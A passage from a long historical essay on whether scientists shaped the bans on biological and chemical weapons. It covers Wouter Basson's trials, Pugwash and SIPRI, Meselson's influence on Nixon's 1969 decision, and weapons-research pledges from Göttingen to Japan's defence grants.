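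Prosecutors brought 67 charges against Basson, ranging from murder to fraud and drug offences, and his trial opened in October 1999. *Twenty years an accused* (2020), a South African law journal article, describes how the case failed. The judge threw out six charges of conspiring to commit crimes abroad. He disbelieved former soldiers who testified about assassinations in the hope of avoiding prosecution, and he found no direct link between Basson and the use of the poisons. In April 2002 he acquitted Basson of all the remaining charges. Three years later the Constitutional Court ruled that the judge had been wrong to dismiss the conspiracy charges. Prosecutors chose not to try Basson again, partly because he could have argued that he had already been acquitted on the same facts.

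Basson was also a doctor, so he could lose his licence even without a criminal conviction. The Health Professions Council of South Africa received complaints around 2000 and began its hearing in 2007. The case nearly collapsed when the main witness against him conceded under cross-examination that Basson's conduct had not been unethical, according to Venter (2026), in *Why HPCSA wants Dr Wouter Basson hauled before disciplinary hearing*. The council had to find another expert.

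Basson argued that he had acted as a soldier and had treated no patients. In December 2013 the panel rejected this defence and found him guilty of unprofessional conduct. It ruled that military orders don't release a doctor from medical ethics (Medical Brief, *SAMA calls for expulsion of Wouter Basson from register*, 2026). It was important for a profession to state this principle, because nearly every weapons scientist can say he was serving his country.

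*Twenty years an accused* lists four charges that the panel upheld. Basson had overseen large-scale production of drugs and tear gas, helped to fill mortar bombs with tear gas, supplied sedatives for kidnappings abroad, and provided cyanide capsules so that captured soldiers could kill themselves. The panel had already cleared him of the charges about illegal research, so the best-known professional verdict against the head of a biological weapons programme did not cover developing biological weapons.

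The case then failed at the penalty stage. The medical profession had condemned Basson so openly that it struggled to find impartial colleagues to judge him. The South African Medical Association and a rural doctors' group petitioned for his removal from the medical register, and two of the panel's members had ties to those groups. They refused to step down, but in 2019 the High Court ordered them to because a reasonable person could suspect them of bias. The council's last appeal failed in February 2020. Medical Brief put the cost of the eight-year effort at 20 million rand and reported that the High Court had called it a "comedy of errors".

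The council charged Basson again in August 2024. Two days before he was due to plead in April 2025, he asked the High Court to stop the proceedings permanently. He argued that his memory of the events had faded and that his expert witness had died, according to Medical Brief's *Wouter Basson accuses HPCSA of ‘persecution’* (2025). The High Court refused his request in early 2026 and said the council should decide his fate, according to Venter's *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson's request to halt disciplinary proceedings*. The hearing can now go ahead, but the council has not yet imposed any penalty, more than 25 years after the first complaints.

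Basson is now 76 and has continued to practise as a cardiologist throughout. In September 2026 he gave a talk about Project Coast in a theatre, and Clarke reported in *Dr Wouter Basson, please tell us who poisoned Siphiwo Mtimkulu* (2026) that it sold out. The Southern Africa Litigation Centre objected in *SALC condemns platforming of “Dr Death” and Project Coast abuses* (2026) that the event appeared to celebrate him and ignore the programme's victims.

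## Did scientists bring about the bans on biological and chemical weapons?

Scientists did more to shape the treaties against biological and chemical weapons than to stop anyone from making the weapons. They mostly acted as advisers, and some had previously worked on the weapons. The best-documented group was Pugwash, the network that Joseph Rotblat helped found in 1957. Perry Robinson, a British chemist, wrote the history of its work on these weapons in 1998. He had taken part in that work for about thirty years, so he knew it well and had reason to think well of it. He called his conclusions tentative because few government files were open and Pugwash members were not allowed to report what others said in private without their consent.

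### Experts from both sides of the Cold War

The Pugwash movement took up germ and gas warfare at its fifth conference, held in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in August 1959. During the Korean War, China and North Korea had accused UN forces of germ warfare, and no international body was ready to investigate. The US Army Chemical Corps had also begun a campaign to persuade Congress and the press that chemical and germ weapons were effective and humane. The conference, which had 26 participants, was the first international meeting of the Cold War at which scientists from East and West who understood these weapons discussed them.

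Several participants had been involved in work on biological or chemical weapons. Theodor Rosebury, who had helped start the American germ programme, drafted part of the final statement. Brock Chisholm, a former head of the World Health Organization, had been involved in Allied preparations for biological warfare. Mikhail Dubinin, a chemist long associated with the Soviet chemical warfare effort, told the meeting that about two milligrams of certain new nerve agents on the skin could kill a man. Western governments still classified even the chemical identity of these agents, and the US Army did not publish its own estimates of the lethal dose for about twenty years. Perry Robinson thought the disclosure remarkable, though a Soviet academician is unlikely to have made it without permission.

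The participants recommended that every country join the Geneva Protocol and that governments give up secrecy in microbiology, toxicology and related research. They did not recommend that scientists refuse weapons work. In their statement, they also warned that inspection would be "incomparably more difficult" for these weapons than for atomic ones.

Five years later Pugwash set up a study group on biological warfare to find out whether inspection could work. The idea came partly from conversations on a beach in Dubrovnik in 1963. Matthew Meselson, one of the biologists there, had just visited the Paris agency that checked whether West Germany and its neighbours were making biological weapons. Its inspectors visited laboratories and looked through production records. The group on the beach proposed trying such inspections in a few countries from both Cold War blocs and neutral Europe.

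Biologists also wanted a forum that physicists did not dominate. In 1962 a Pugwash working group had agreed that the procedures for eliminating nuclear weapons would also be adequate for biological ones. Perry Robinson found this astonishing. Many countries could make germ weapons, so an approach designed for two superpowers was a poor fit.

The study group met seven times between 1964 and 1969 and involved 64 people from 16 countries. Sweden supplied the money for its plans. In 1966 the Swedish government set up SIPRI, which took over so much of the group's work that the group stopped meeting for a time. The institute sponsored trial inspections in different parts of Europe and laboratory research on detecting microbes quickly. It also produced a six-volume study of chemical and biological warfare. From late 1968 its staff sent draft chapters to the diplomats discussing these weapons in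 Geneva.

The diplomats did not adopt the main things SIPRI wanted. By early 1971 the governments negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention were deciding against any serious verification. Britain had also proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons despite SIPRI's opposition. SIPRI feared that leaving out chemical weapons would seem to condone American use of chemicals in Vietnam.

Perry Robinson still gives Pugwash some credit for the treaty. SIPRI had told British ministers what it had learned from the trial inspections, and encouraged their initiative before they announced it. Ministers hoped that once the United States joined a treaty on germ weapons, it would find it harder to stay outside the Geneva Protocol, and this happened. But SIPRI failed to get the scope or the verification it wanted, so its influence on the treaty itself must have been limited.

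### Trial inspections and a textile solvent

Pugwash had a clearer effect on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A new study group held 25 meetings between 1974 and 1992, with 312 participants from 38 countries. It worked on how inspectors could satisfy themselves that a civilian chemical plant was not making weapons while letting the company keep its trade secrets.

The group tested inspections at real sites in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979, Switzerland in 1982 and East Germany in 1987. Companies such as Shell and Bayer cooperated. Through these visits, the industry learned what a treaty would require of it, before diplomats were ready to ask. Governments later ran their own trial inspections, and the study group compared the results.

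The Pugwash study group worked on thiodiglycol, a chemical that Iraq had bought on the world market to make mustard gas. Textile companies used it as a solvent and other manufacturers turned it into ordinary products, so a simple ban would have hurt legitimate users. In 1990 the study group and SIPRI examined how much thiodiglycol the world normally produced and consumed. They used the findings to compare the draft treaty's rival methods for detecting diversion to weapons. According to Perry Robinson, the study influenced the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. This is one of the most specific effects he claims for Pugwash, and a historian could check it against successive drafts of the treaty.

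In all, he counted 645 people from 46 countries who took part in Pugwash's work on these weapons, or in closely associated projects, between August 1959 and March 1998. People from seven countries, led by the United States and Britain, did more than half of it. These totals measure participation and are weak evidence of its effect. By 1992 government negotiators outnumbered the independent experts at the workshops. This gave the experts access to the negotiators but made it harder to tell whose ideas prevailed. Some national Pugwash groups, most notably the Japanese one, thought this closeness to officials compromised the movement.

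Pugwash may have done most to make the idea of a chemical weapons treaty respectable. In the late 1960s officials in leading Western countries often mocked it, but twenty years later it was mainstream policy. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s and the end of the Cold War also changed minds. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their stocks. Perry Robinson himself thought the chemical industry might have joined the negotiations without Pugwash, though probably more slowly and with more friction.

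Pugwash brought together people with technical knowledge, including some from military laboratories, and put them in touch with officials, without relying on a boycott. Most of its practical effort went into verification, which would make a ban depend less on individual scientists refusing to break it.

### Meselson and the 1969 decision

The strongest claim for a single scientist's influence is about Meselson's role in President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons on 25 November 1969. Meselson told the story at the age of 94 in Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. In the summer of 1963, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired him to study nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them and asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. On a visit to Fort Detrick, he asked a colonel why the United States was making anthrax, and the colonel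 said it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

Meselson realised that the best reason to stop developing germ weapons was that they were cheap, so poorer countries could copy them. Officials could accept this argument without finding germ warfare immoral.

He also had unusual access to the White House. Henry Kissinger, who became Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, was a friend from Harvard, where they had worked in neighbouring buildings. Meselson sent him papers, and the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists one from that September, a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol for private circulation. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly microbe from space, and Kissinger told him that it had impressed the president.

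On 25 July 1969 Meselson and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired a meeting of 29 scientists, lawyers and other experts in Massachusetts. Michael Guhin, who handled the subject on Kissinger's staff, is listed as a participant. The following month Joseph Slater, president of the Salk Institute, reported to Kissinger that the group thought biological weapons added nothing to the American nuclear deterrent (Slater, 1969). James Russell Wiggins, a former newspaper editor and UN ambassador, made the boldest suggestion, which was that the United States give up researching, making, stockpiling and using biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same.

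By then the government had already begun to review its policy. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) shows from declassified documents that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review on 30 April because he expected growing criticism. That summer the president's scientific advisers recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. In October Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, urged Kissinger to act on their advice. By 17 November State Department officials were advising their secretary to support Laird, who wanted to keep only defensive research.

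The National Security Council met the next day. According to a summary of the minutes in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the meeting was mainly about chemical weapons, which suggests that the biological decision was no longer very controversial. Scientists inside and outside government had helped to prepare that decision, but they were pressing for something the defence secretary already partly supported.

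On the evening of the announcement, Meselson telephoned Kissinger and asked whether his paper had been useful. According to the White House note of the call, Kissinger said it had been good because it showed people inside and outside the government working together. He added that acting quietly had made it hard to organise opposition. Kissinger may just have been polite to a friend, and he did not say that the paper had changed anyone's mind. Neither he nor Nixon mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

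### Were toxins chemicals or germs?

The evidence that Meselson changed the decision on toxins is better. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as botulinum toxin, which comes from bacteria. Nixon's statement had not mentioned them. The army held 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of another bacterial toxin meant to make people ill without killing them. If toxins counted as chemicals, the army could keep these stocks.

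In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper called *What Policy for Toxins?*. Much of it dealt with military details. Nerve agents can pass through the skin, so enemy troops have to wear cumbersome suits. Toxins do not pass through the skin, so soldiers would need only a mask, but unprotected civilians would suffer heavy casualties. An effective toxin weapon might let a poor country attack a large area cheaply. If the army went on with secret toxin research, it could not open Fort Detrick to show the world that germ weapons work had ended.

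He added a section on the president's credibility, in which he quoted a *Washington Post* editorial on Nixon's announcement: "He can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism."

According to Meselson, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep all toxins and the State Department wanted to give them all up. Kissinger recommended a compromise that would ban toxins made by living organisms but allow those made by chemists. In February 1970 Nixon chose the complete ban. Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on credibility was the only part that had mattered to the president.

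If this is right, a scientist's paper helped to persuade a president to go further than his closest adviser had recommended. But Meselson was recalling a second-hand account more than fifty years later, and he got some details wrong. For example, he remembered the editorial contrasting botulism with nerve gas, but his own paper shows that it was typhoid. And the argument that worked was a journalist's point about how the president would look. It depended on the revulsion that readers of the *Post* already felt at using disease as a weapon.

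### Other explanations for Nixon's choice

Many accounts emphasise the doubtful military value of germ weapons. Meselson told Statecraft that the armed services had shown little interest in buying them, because commanders couldn't predict their effects well enough to plan an attack. He doubted that the military had ever standardised one, though he had written in his 2001 article that it standardised tularaemia, a bacterial disease, as a lethal agent.

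*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, instead presents Nixon's renunciation as a misleading message to other countries that germ weapons were not worth the effort. Secret American field trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a huge scale. On this view, the purpose was to keep poor states from acquiring a cheap answer to American nuclear weapons. This is close to Meselson's argument, though American defence planners could have reached it without him.

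The two explanations are compatible. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained little from germ weapons even if they worked, and it had good reason to discourage others from building them.

The Vietnam War also gave the administration a reason to act. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the American use of herbicides and tear gas there. Nixon could answer some of this criticism by giving up germ weapons, which his forces were not using, while keeping the herbicides and tear gas. In February 1970 Guhin put tear gas use in Vietnam at roughly 100 tons a month, and the administration planned to say that the Geneva Protocol did not forbid it.

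Accidents added to the pressure. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after the army tested the nerve agent VX. The deaths made people suspicious of the whole programme, but they cannot explain why Nixon gave up germ weapons and kept nerve gas.

Scientists had more success against biological weapons, which the military had less to lose by giving up, than against chemical ones. Meselson and his colleagues had concerns about both, and the Geneva Protocol covered both. But Nixon's first instruction in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) was to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and treat the two separately. The United States kept its nerve gas for retaliation. Even Slater's group had thought a limited chemical deterrent in Europe might be reasonable.

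Their advice could still have mattered, because a programme with little value can last for years if no senior official examines it. Meselson wrote that policymakers had not reviewed this one for fifteen years. According to a 1969 staff summary for the National Security Council, the United States had no coherent policy on chemical and biological warfare. Scientists helped to get the subject examined, but so did the journalist Seymour Hersh, who published a book on it in 1968, and Richard McCarthy, a New York congressman who publicised the programme in 1969.

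### An older rule against poison

Perry Robinson thought the modern treaties built on a taboo that Pugwash had not created. In his view, people in many cultures had condemned poison and disease as weapons for thousands of years.

The political scientist Richard Price gave a more complicated history in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). European rulers and lawyers had long treated poison as a treacherous weapon that let the weak kill the strong. When the Hague delegates banned gas shells in 1899, no army yet had a useful one. Alfred Mahan, an American naval delegate, objected that it made no sense to forbid suffocating men with gas while allowing navies to drown them by torpedoing ships, and the United States did not join the ban.

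Germany's use of cylinders at Ypres got round the ban's wording. Price argues that the ban still mattered because it had marked gas as a special kind of weapon whose use needed an excuse. He attributes the taboo's survival to a series of political choices and accidents, not to gas being naturally more repulsive than high explosive. To win support for their industry, American gas enthusiasts exaggerated what gas could do to cities, which frightened the public and unintentionally strengthened the taboo.

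Experts resisted the ban again at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. A technical subcommittee that included chemists advised that governments could realistically only limit gas attacks on cities and civilians. The American delegation proposed a complete ban anyway, supported by military advisers and a huge number of public petitions. The proposal became a treaty, which the Senate approved in 1922, but it never took effect because France did not ratify it.

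The taboo came to cover germ weapons in a similar way. At the Geneva conference of 1925, the Polish delegate, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, proposed extending the ban on gas to bacteriological warfare. Few people then knew much about how germ warfare might be fought. Governments accepted his proposal long before Pugwash or SIPRI existed.

Campaigners outside science helped keep the issue in public view. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which grew out of a women's peace congress at The Hague in 1915, campaigned against gas through the 1920s and in 1929 held an international conference in Frankfurt on modern warfare and civilians. One of its leading speakers on gas was Gertrud Woker, a Swiss biochemist who gave the campaign technical authority. The league provided her with an audience and an organisation that her profession did not.

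Pacifists kept a vigil outside Fort Detrick from 1959 to 1961. When Kissinger summarised for Nixon the praise for the president's 1969 announcement, he listed a Quaker lobbyist as well as scientists.

### Testing the theories

Political scientists have proposed several ways experts or campaigners can change what governments do. Peter Haas set out one in a 1992 article in *International Organization*. It depends on an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Governments turn to such a network when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. Its members can then define the problem and the options, and some take official posts.

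Haas also wrote that to test for influence, a researcher has to identify the members and their beliefs, trace their contacts with decision-makers, consider other explanations, and find a plausible outcome that the experts' influence prevented. The chemical treaty fits his theory fairly well, because diplomats did not know how to inspect a chemical factory and Pugwash gave them tested methods. It is harder to show what the diplomats would have done without that help, though a researcher could start with the thiodiglycol study.

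Nixon's 1969 decision passes the test less easily. Meselson's contacts are well documented, but Laird was already moving towards the same result, so it is unclear what outcome Meselson prevented. For the toxin decision, we know the alternative was Kissinger's compromise, but the persuasive argument was about politics, in which Meselson had no special expertise.

In the same issue of the journal, Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control. Around 1960, American strategists worked out how rivals could make war less likely by limiting their weapons without disarming. The Kennedy administration adopted much of their thinking, and it reached Soviet officials partly through Pugwash. Adler thought theory mattered so much because no one had experienced a war between nuclear powers. His account explains why Meselson based his case against germ weapons on national interest and the danger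 of proliferation, but not why the public already found those weapons repugnant.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes how a new norm spreads. People who campaign for the norm, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to accept it. After a tipping point, often when about a third of countries have accepted it, others follow because they want to be respectable. Eventually people take the norm for granted.

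By this measure, the norm against using chemical and germ weapons was well established before Meselson's papers reached the White House. Slater's letter says 69 countries had ratified the Geneva Protocol, a number equal to more than half the United Nations' membership. The idea of banning possession of the weapons was newer, and scientists had more to do with that ban.

Norm entrepreneurs usually try to draw attention to their cause, but Meselson told Statecraft that he had wanted to avoid publicity about germ weapons, in case it gave someone the idea of making them. He wrote mostly for private readers, though he also campaigned publicly, helping to organise a scientists' petition to President Johnson in 1967 and testifying to the Senate in 1969. The women's league and the Red Cross, which appealed against gas in 1918, fit the theory better.

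### Did scientists make the taboo or use it?

If scientists had created the taboo on these weapons, they should have condemned them first, with governments and the public following. For gas, the order was largely the reverse. Diplomats banned gas shells in 1899, chemists developed gas weapons during the First World War, and the American Chemical Society opposed a ban on gas in 1925. The taboo survived opposition from the profession that knew most about gas, so it cannot have depended entirely on chemists' support.

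Scientists campaigned at least as hard against nuclear weapons, and Pugwash was better known for that than for its work on biological or chemical weapons. Yet the nuclear powers never agreed to a ban. This suggests that the campaigns against biological and chemical weapons benefited from the older rule against poison, which had no nuclear equivalent. But governments also valued nuclear weapons far more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that rule from the effect of military usefulness.

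Government records could still support the view that scientists helped bring about the bans. They might show that officials objected to germ weapons only after scientists gave them reasons to, or that countries with active scientific networks opposed the weapons more strongly than similar countries without them. Sweden would be a poor test, because its government already favoured disarmament when it funded SIPRI.

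The evidence so far fits the view that scientists drew on an existing taboo against using germ weapons and helped extend it to developing them. In his toxin paper, Meselson predicted that a complete renunciation would reinforce the attitudes that "incline technical personnel not to work in this area", so he expected refusal to follow from the ban rather than cause it. The ban did not produce enough refusal in the Soviet Union to stop its secret programme.

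## Have pledges not to do weapons research held?

More than 5,000 American scientists signed a petition against chemical and biological weapons in the winter of 1966–67, but signing did not commit them to refuse any work. Two Harvard professors, Matthew Meselson and the biochemist John Edsall, collected the names and sent the petition to President Johnson on 14 February 1967. In their press release, *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967), they counted 17 Nobel laureates among the signers. The petition asked Johnson to order a study of American policy, stop using tear gas and crop-killing chemicals in Vietnam, and declare that the United States would not be the first to use chemical or biological weapons.

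Kramer reports in *Scientists Consider, And Act On, Dangers of Biological Warfare* that the organisers mailed only about 3,000 copies. Most went to members of the Federation of American Scientists, which had formed after the Second World War to oppose military control of atomic energy. Meselson was amazed to get back more signatures than he had sent copies, but many of the people he wrote to were likely to agree with him. The army could also ignore the protest without losing staff because, as Kramer noted, it did not come from scientists who had worked on the weapons.

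Johnson's science adviser took the petition seriously. In a memo the same day, *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons*, Hornig (1967) suggested that the president announce a policy of "no first use", except for tear gas and herbicides. With that exception, the policy would not have addressed the signers' complaint about Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had earlier agreed to such a statement but did not want to push for it over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hornig gave Johnson two options to approve or reject, and the president marked neither. The policy review that the scientists wanted began two years later, under Nixon.

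### Microbiologists and Fort Detrick

The germ-weapons programme did need microbiologists, and they were much less willing to condemn it. A committee of the American Society for Microbiology advised Fort Detrick, and committee members needed security clearances. Vogel lists 20 presidents of the society between 1930 and 1970 who had some connection with biological weapons research. One of them, Riley Housewright, was Detrick's scientific director during his presidency in 1966.

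Some members first learned of the committee in January 1967, when the journal *Science* described it. At the annual meeting that spring, protesters forced a vote on abolishing it. They lost by about 300 to 30, one of Detrick's defenders later recalled.

In November 1967 the committee voted unanimously to disband, though its members disagreed about why. The chairman, James Moulder, thought the society should not keep a standing committee for any government agency. Others wanted to help Detrick more and thought a committee that met twice a year was useless. The society's leaders accepted the recommendation in May 1968. Then the new president, Salvador Luria, a molecular biologist who opposed the Vietnam War, praised the decision in a speech as an ethical stand. Members were furious, and at a meeting the next day they voted 172 to 58 to bring the committee back.

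Luria apologised for giving his personal view and put the question to the society's wider council in a postal ballot. This time he and his allies avoided ethics and argued that the committee was bad for the profession. They won, and the society told Detrick in October that it had ended the committee. Many microbiologists would accept a break with Detrick only if it did not imply that their colleagues had done wrong.

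Fort Detrick planned a scientific symposium for its 25th anniversary in 1968. After a campaign by scientists in New York, 16 of the 20 invited speakers withdrew, but Detrick found substitutes and held the symposium anyway.

Neither protest took researchers away from the programme, and Detrick still had nearly 1,500 employees when Nixon ended its weapons work in 1969. But according to Vogel, the White House review before that decision concluded that such protests had made the programme a political embarrassment. Afterwards, the society passed a resolution praising Nixon and lobbied to protect its members' jobs at Detrick.

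### What did biologists promise in the 1980s?

In the 1980s the Council for Responsible Genetics, an American non-profit, helped to run a pledge in which biologists promised "not to engage knowingly in research and teaching" that would advance the development of chemical and biological warfare agents. More than 800 scientists in the United States had signed by 10 October 1989, when Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel-winning biochemist, wrote to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg to ask for his support.

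The word "knowingly" made the promise fair, because no biologist can foresee every use of a published result, but it also left a large gap. A signer could work on one part of a secret project without learning its purpose, or could choose not to ask. A signer could also accept funding in good conscience if they believed the sponsor's assurance that the work was defensive, though scientists disagreed about whether defensive research was harmless. The pledge began by stating that the signers opposed any military use of their research, but they promised only not to help develop the weapons.

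The pledge included no way to check whether signers kept their word. Anfinsen did not present it as a substitute for inspection, and the organisers planned to take the signatures to the 1991 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, along with a call for stronger verification. The conference set up an expert group to study verification, but many governments wanted such a group regardless of the pledge.

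Anfinsen saw the danger in growing military interest in biology, at home and abroad. His main example was that the previous US administration had quadrupled funding for the army's biological defence research. Later the same month, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected to Britain and began to reveal a secret weapons programme far larger than anything the letter described. That programme would have kept all its scientists even if every American biologist had signed and kept the pledge.

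### Refusing missile-defence money

Physicists made a promise that was easier to check. In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles, officially named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). His administration proposed spending $26 billion on research over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* (1985). In June 1985 David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund at Cornell University began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to Physics Today. Physicists at the University of Illinois started a similar one, and the two campaigns merged.

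A signer only had to know who funded a piece of research, not judge what it might lead to. Colleagues could usually find out the funder too, because universities keep records of their grants.

A large share of the country's leading academic physicists signed the pledge. At Princeton, 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics had signed by October 1985, according to the newspaper report *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed nationwide, and Physics Today reported that the organisers claimed majorities in 59 physics departments. That September, the magazine now called OPN reported that 57 per cent of professors in the top 20 departments had signed.

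The programme needed other people more than it needed these professors. Most of its money went to companies and government weapons laboratories, and the office that funded university research had received about 3,000 inquiries from scientists in the spring of 1985, before the boycott began. John Kogut, who helped start the Illinois petition, told Physics Today that he did not expect a rival petition, because few physicists would publicly support space-based defences even if they wanted to work on them. This suggests that the boycott had made the work embarrassing, but that some scientists would still quietly take the money.

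The best-known departure was that of Peter Hagelstein, whom the programme did need. He was the main designer of an X-ray laser that had helped to inspire SDI, and he resigned from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 1986 (*So They Say*, The Scientist). Livermore continued developing the laser without him. In June 1986, scientists who worked or had worked at government and industrial laboratories expressed "serious concerns" in *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986). Scientists in such jobs could lose much more by refusing than a professor with other funding could.

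The organisers' main aim was political. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, argued that Congress would see every university application for SDI funding as a scientific endorsement. The pledge, as reproduced by the American Physical Society, also warned about lending prestige to the programme. But Congress roughly doubled the SDI budget between 1985 and 1986, to nearly $3 billion, and kept increasing it for the next few years. Alexander DeVolpi, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, said that SDI funding there had grown while support for energy research declined (Physics Today, June 1986).

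Each year Congress gave the administration less than it asked for, and the boycott may have helped. But the budget deficit was also large, and many experts doubted the system would work. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, called it "hare-brained nonsense". Physicists who agreed with him turned down money for research they expected to fail, which is easier than refusing to build a weapon that works.

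The boycott also persuaded some other scientists to take a position. About 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted on resolutions about military funding, and 57 per cent supported one refusing to lend SDI the society's support, according to Shulman in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*. Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had once run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, shared the concern about SDI but objected to the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he warned against restraining university research and putting pressure on colleagues. He had a point, since a graduate student in a department where most professors had signed might have been afraid to apply for SDI funding, but a pledge is unlikely to create a taboo without putting pressure on anyone.

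The pledge covered only SDI money and had no end date. In 1993 the Clinton administration closed the SDI office and gave its work to a new agency with a different name. Missile-defence research continued, but the pledge no longer clearly applied to it.

### The eighteen physicists of Göttingen

In 1957 eighteen West German nuclear physicists publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons, which their government had promised its allies in 1954 not to make. The dispute was over whether the new German army should have tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on the battlefield. Some of the physicists first tried to dissuade ministers in private, according to the University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*. When that failed, the eighteen published a declaration on 12 April.

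In the *Göttingen Declaration*, Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957) explained that a tactical bomb was as destructive as any other atomic bomb. They said none of them would take part "in any way" in making, testing or using atomic weapons, but promised to keep working on the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

The physicists who pledged in the 1957 Göttingen declaration not to work on nuclear weapons would have been valuable to a German bomb project. Six of them, including Heisenberg, Hahn and von Weizsäcker, had been held at Farm Hall after the war. Max Born, who had turned down Haber's gas work in the First World War, also signed. But the West German army did not need physicists to obtain American weapons. In March 1958 parliament voted to allow nuclear arms for the army, which then acquired aircraft and missiles for warheads that stayed under American control.

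The eighteen seem to have kept their promise, but it was never tested. In late 1957 West Germany's defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, began secret talks with France and Italy about making nuclear weapons together. Charles de Gaulle ended the talks in 1958, before Strauss needed to recruit anyone. The public refusal by the country's most famous physicists might have made recruitment harder, though a joint project could have relied on French scientists.

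The declaration also helped the physicists. West Germany had been free to pursue nuclear research only since 1955, and they wanted the public to associate it with electricity, not bombs. Lorenz's dissertation on the declaration examines public relations as one of their motives, alongside responsibility. Wanting good publicity does not make their promise less sincere, and it may have given them another reason to keep it.

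### Japan's universities and the defence ministry

In 1950, a year after it was founded, the Science Council of Japan vowed never to do research for war, out of remorse for what scientists had done in the Second World War. It made a similar vow in 1967, after news that the US Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan. The council has about 210 full members and is widely seen as the voice of some 840,000 scientists, according to France Diplomatie's *Grand débat autour de la recherche à des fins militaires*.

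Individual scientists did not sign either statement. For decades most of them had little military funding to refuse, because the defence establishment had no large fund for university research. In 2015, the defence ministry began offering grants for basic research that might later be useful for military equipment.

The Science Council of Japan responded in March 2017 with its *Statement on Research for Military Security*. The statement affirmed the two older vows and objected that ministry officials, not outside experts, oversaw the research while it was under way. It asked each university to set up its own system for reviewing proposals that might have military uses, but it did not tell universities to refuse the money.

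The defence ministry publishes the number of applications, which shows what happened next. The figures up to 2025 come from its *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について* (2025). Those for 2026 come from *日本“军事研究”资助应征数激增* (2026), in which the Russian news agency Sputnik relayed a report by the Japanese agency Kyodo.

| Year | University applications | All applications | University share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 109 | 53% |
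| 2016 | 23 | 44 | 52% |
| 2017 | 22 | 104 | 21% |
| 2018 | 12 | 73 | 16% |
| 2019 | 9 | 101 | 9% |
| 2020 | 9 | 120 | 8% |
| 2021 | 12 | 91 | 13% |
| 2022 | 11 | 102 | 11% |
| 2023 | 23 | 119 | 19% |
| 2024 | 44 | 203 | 22% |
| 2025 | 123 | 340 | 36% |
| 2026 | 291 | 560 | 52% |

University applications fell most sharply in 2016, before the council's statement. This does not look like a boycott, because applications from companies and public research institutes fell just as steeply. In 2017 the government increased the fund's budget about eighteenfold, to 11 billion yen. Companies submitted more than five times as many applications as the year before, but universities submitted one fewer. Univ Journal attributed the universities' restraint to the council's statement. Over the next two years, university applications fell to nine.

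Some universities went further than the council had asked. Hokkaido University withdrew from the programme in 2018, according to the Communist Party's news service, Japan Press (2019). Japan Press also quoted the astrophysicist Ikeuchi Satoru, who thought the council's position might explain the decline but warned that a few institutions had come to depend on the money.

This is better evidence of actual refusal than a list of signatures, but the refusal did not shrink the programme. The fund's budget stayed at about 10 billion yen a year, and companies and public institutes submitted enough applications to use the money. At most, the ministry lost access to particular university researchers.

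The restraint lasted about six years. University applications doubled in 2023, almost doubled again in 2024, and rose by much more in 2025 and 2026. In October 2026 the ministry chose 47 projects, 30 of them led by universities. Eleven universities won funding for the first time, including Nagoya, Osaka and Keio.

Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes the change to financial pressure and shifting attitudes. The council had also softened its position. In 2022 it acknowledged that dual-use research was hard to separate from other research, though it did not withdraw the 2017 statement. Mulko's *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военные исследования* (2026) reports that Misato Matsuoka of Teikyo University described the council's approach since then as more measured.

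The ministry also made the money easier to accept. In 2025 it began giving grants for researchers' own projects, in addition to commissioning research. It now plans to use grants for nearly the whole programme, according to *日本防卫省拟改革科研体制 扩大与大学及民间企业合作* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix. The move to grants partly answers the council's complaint about official control, but the fund's purpose is the same.

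In June 2025 parliament passed a law to change the council from a government body into a separate corporation in October 2026. The prime minister appoints its auditors. The government argued that the change would make the council more independent, while many scientists feared the opposite. The change may affect whether the council makes another statement like the one in 2017, but it cannot explain the rise in applications, because universities had applied before it took effect.

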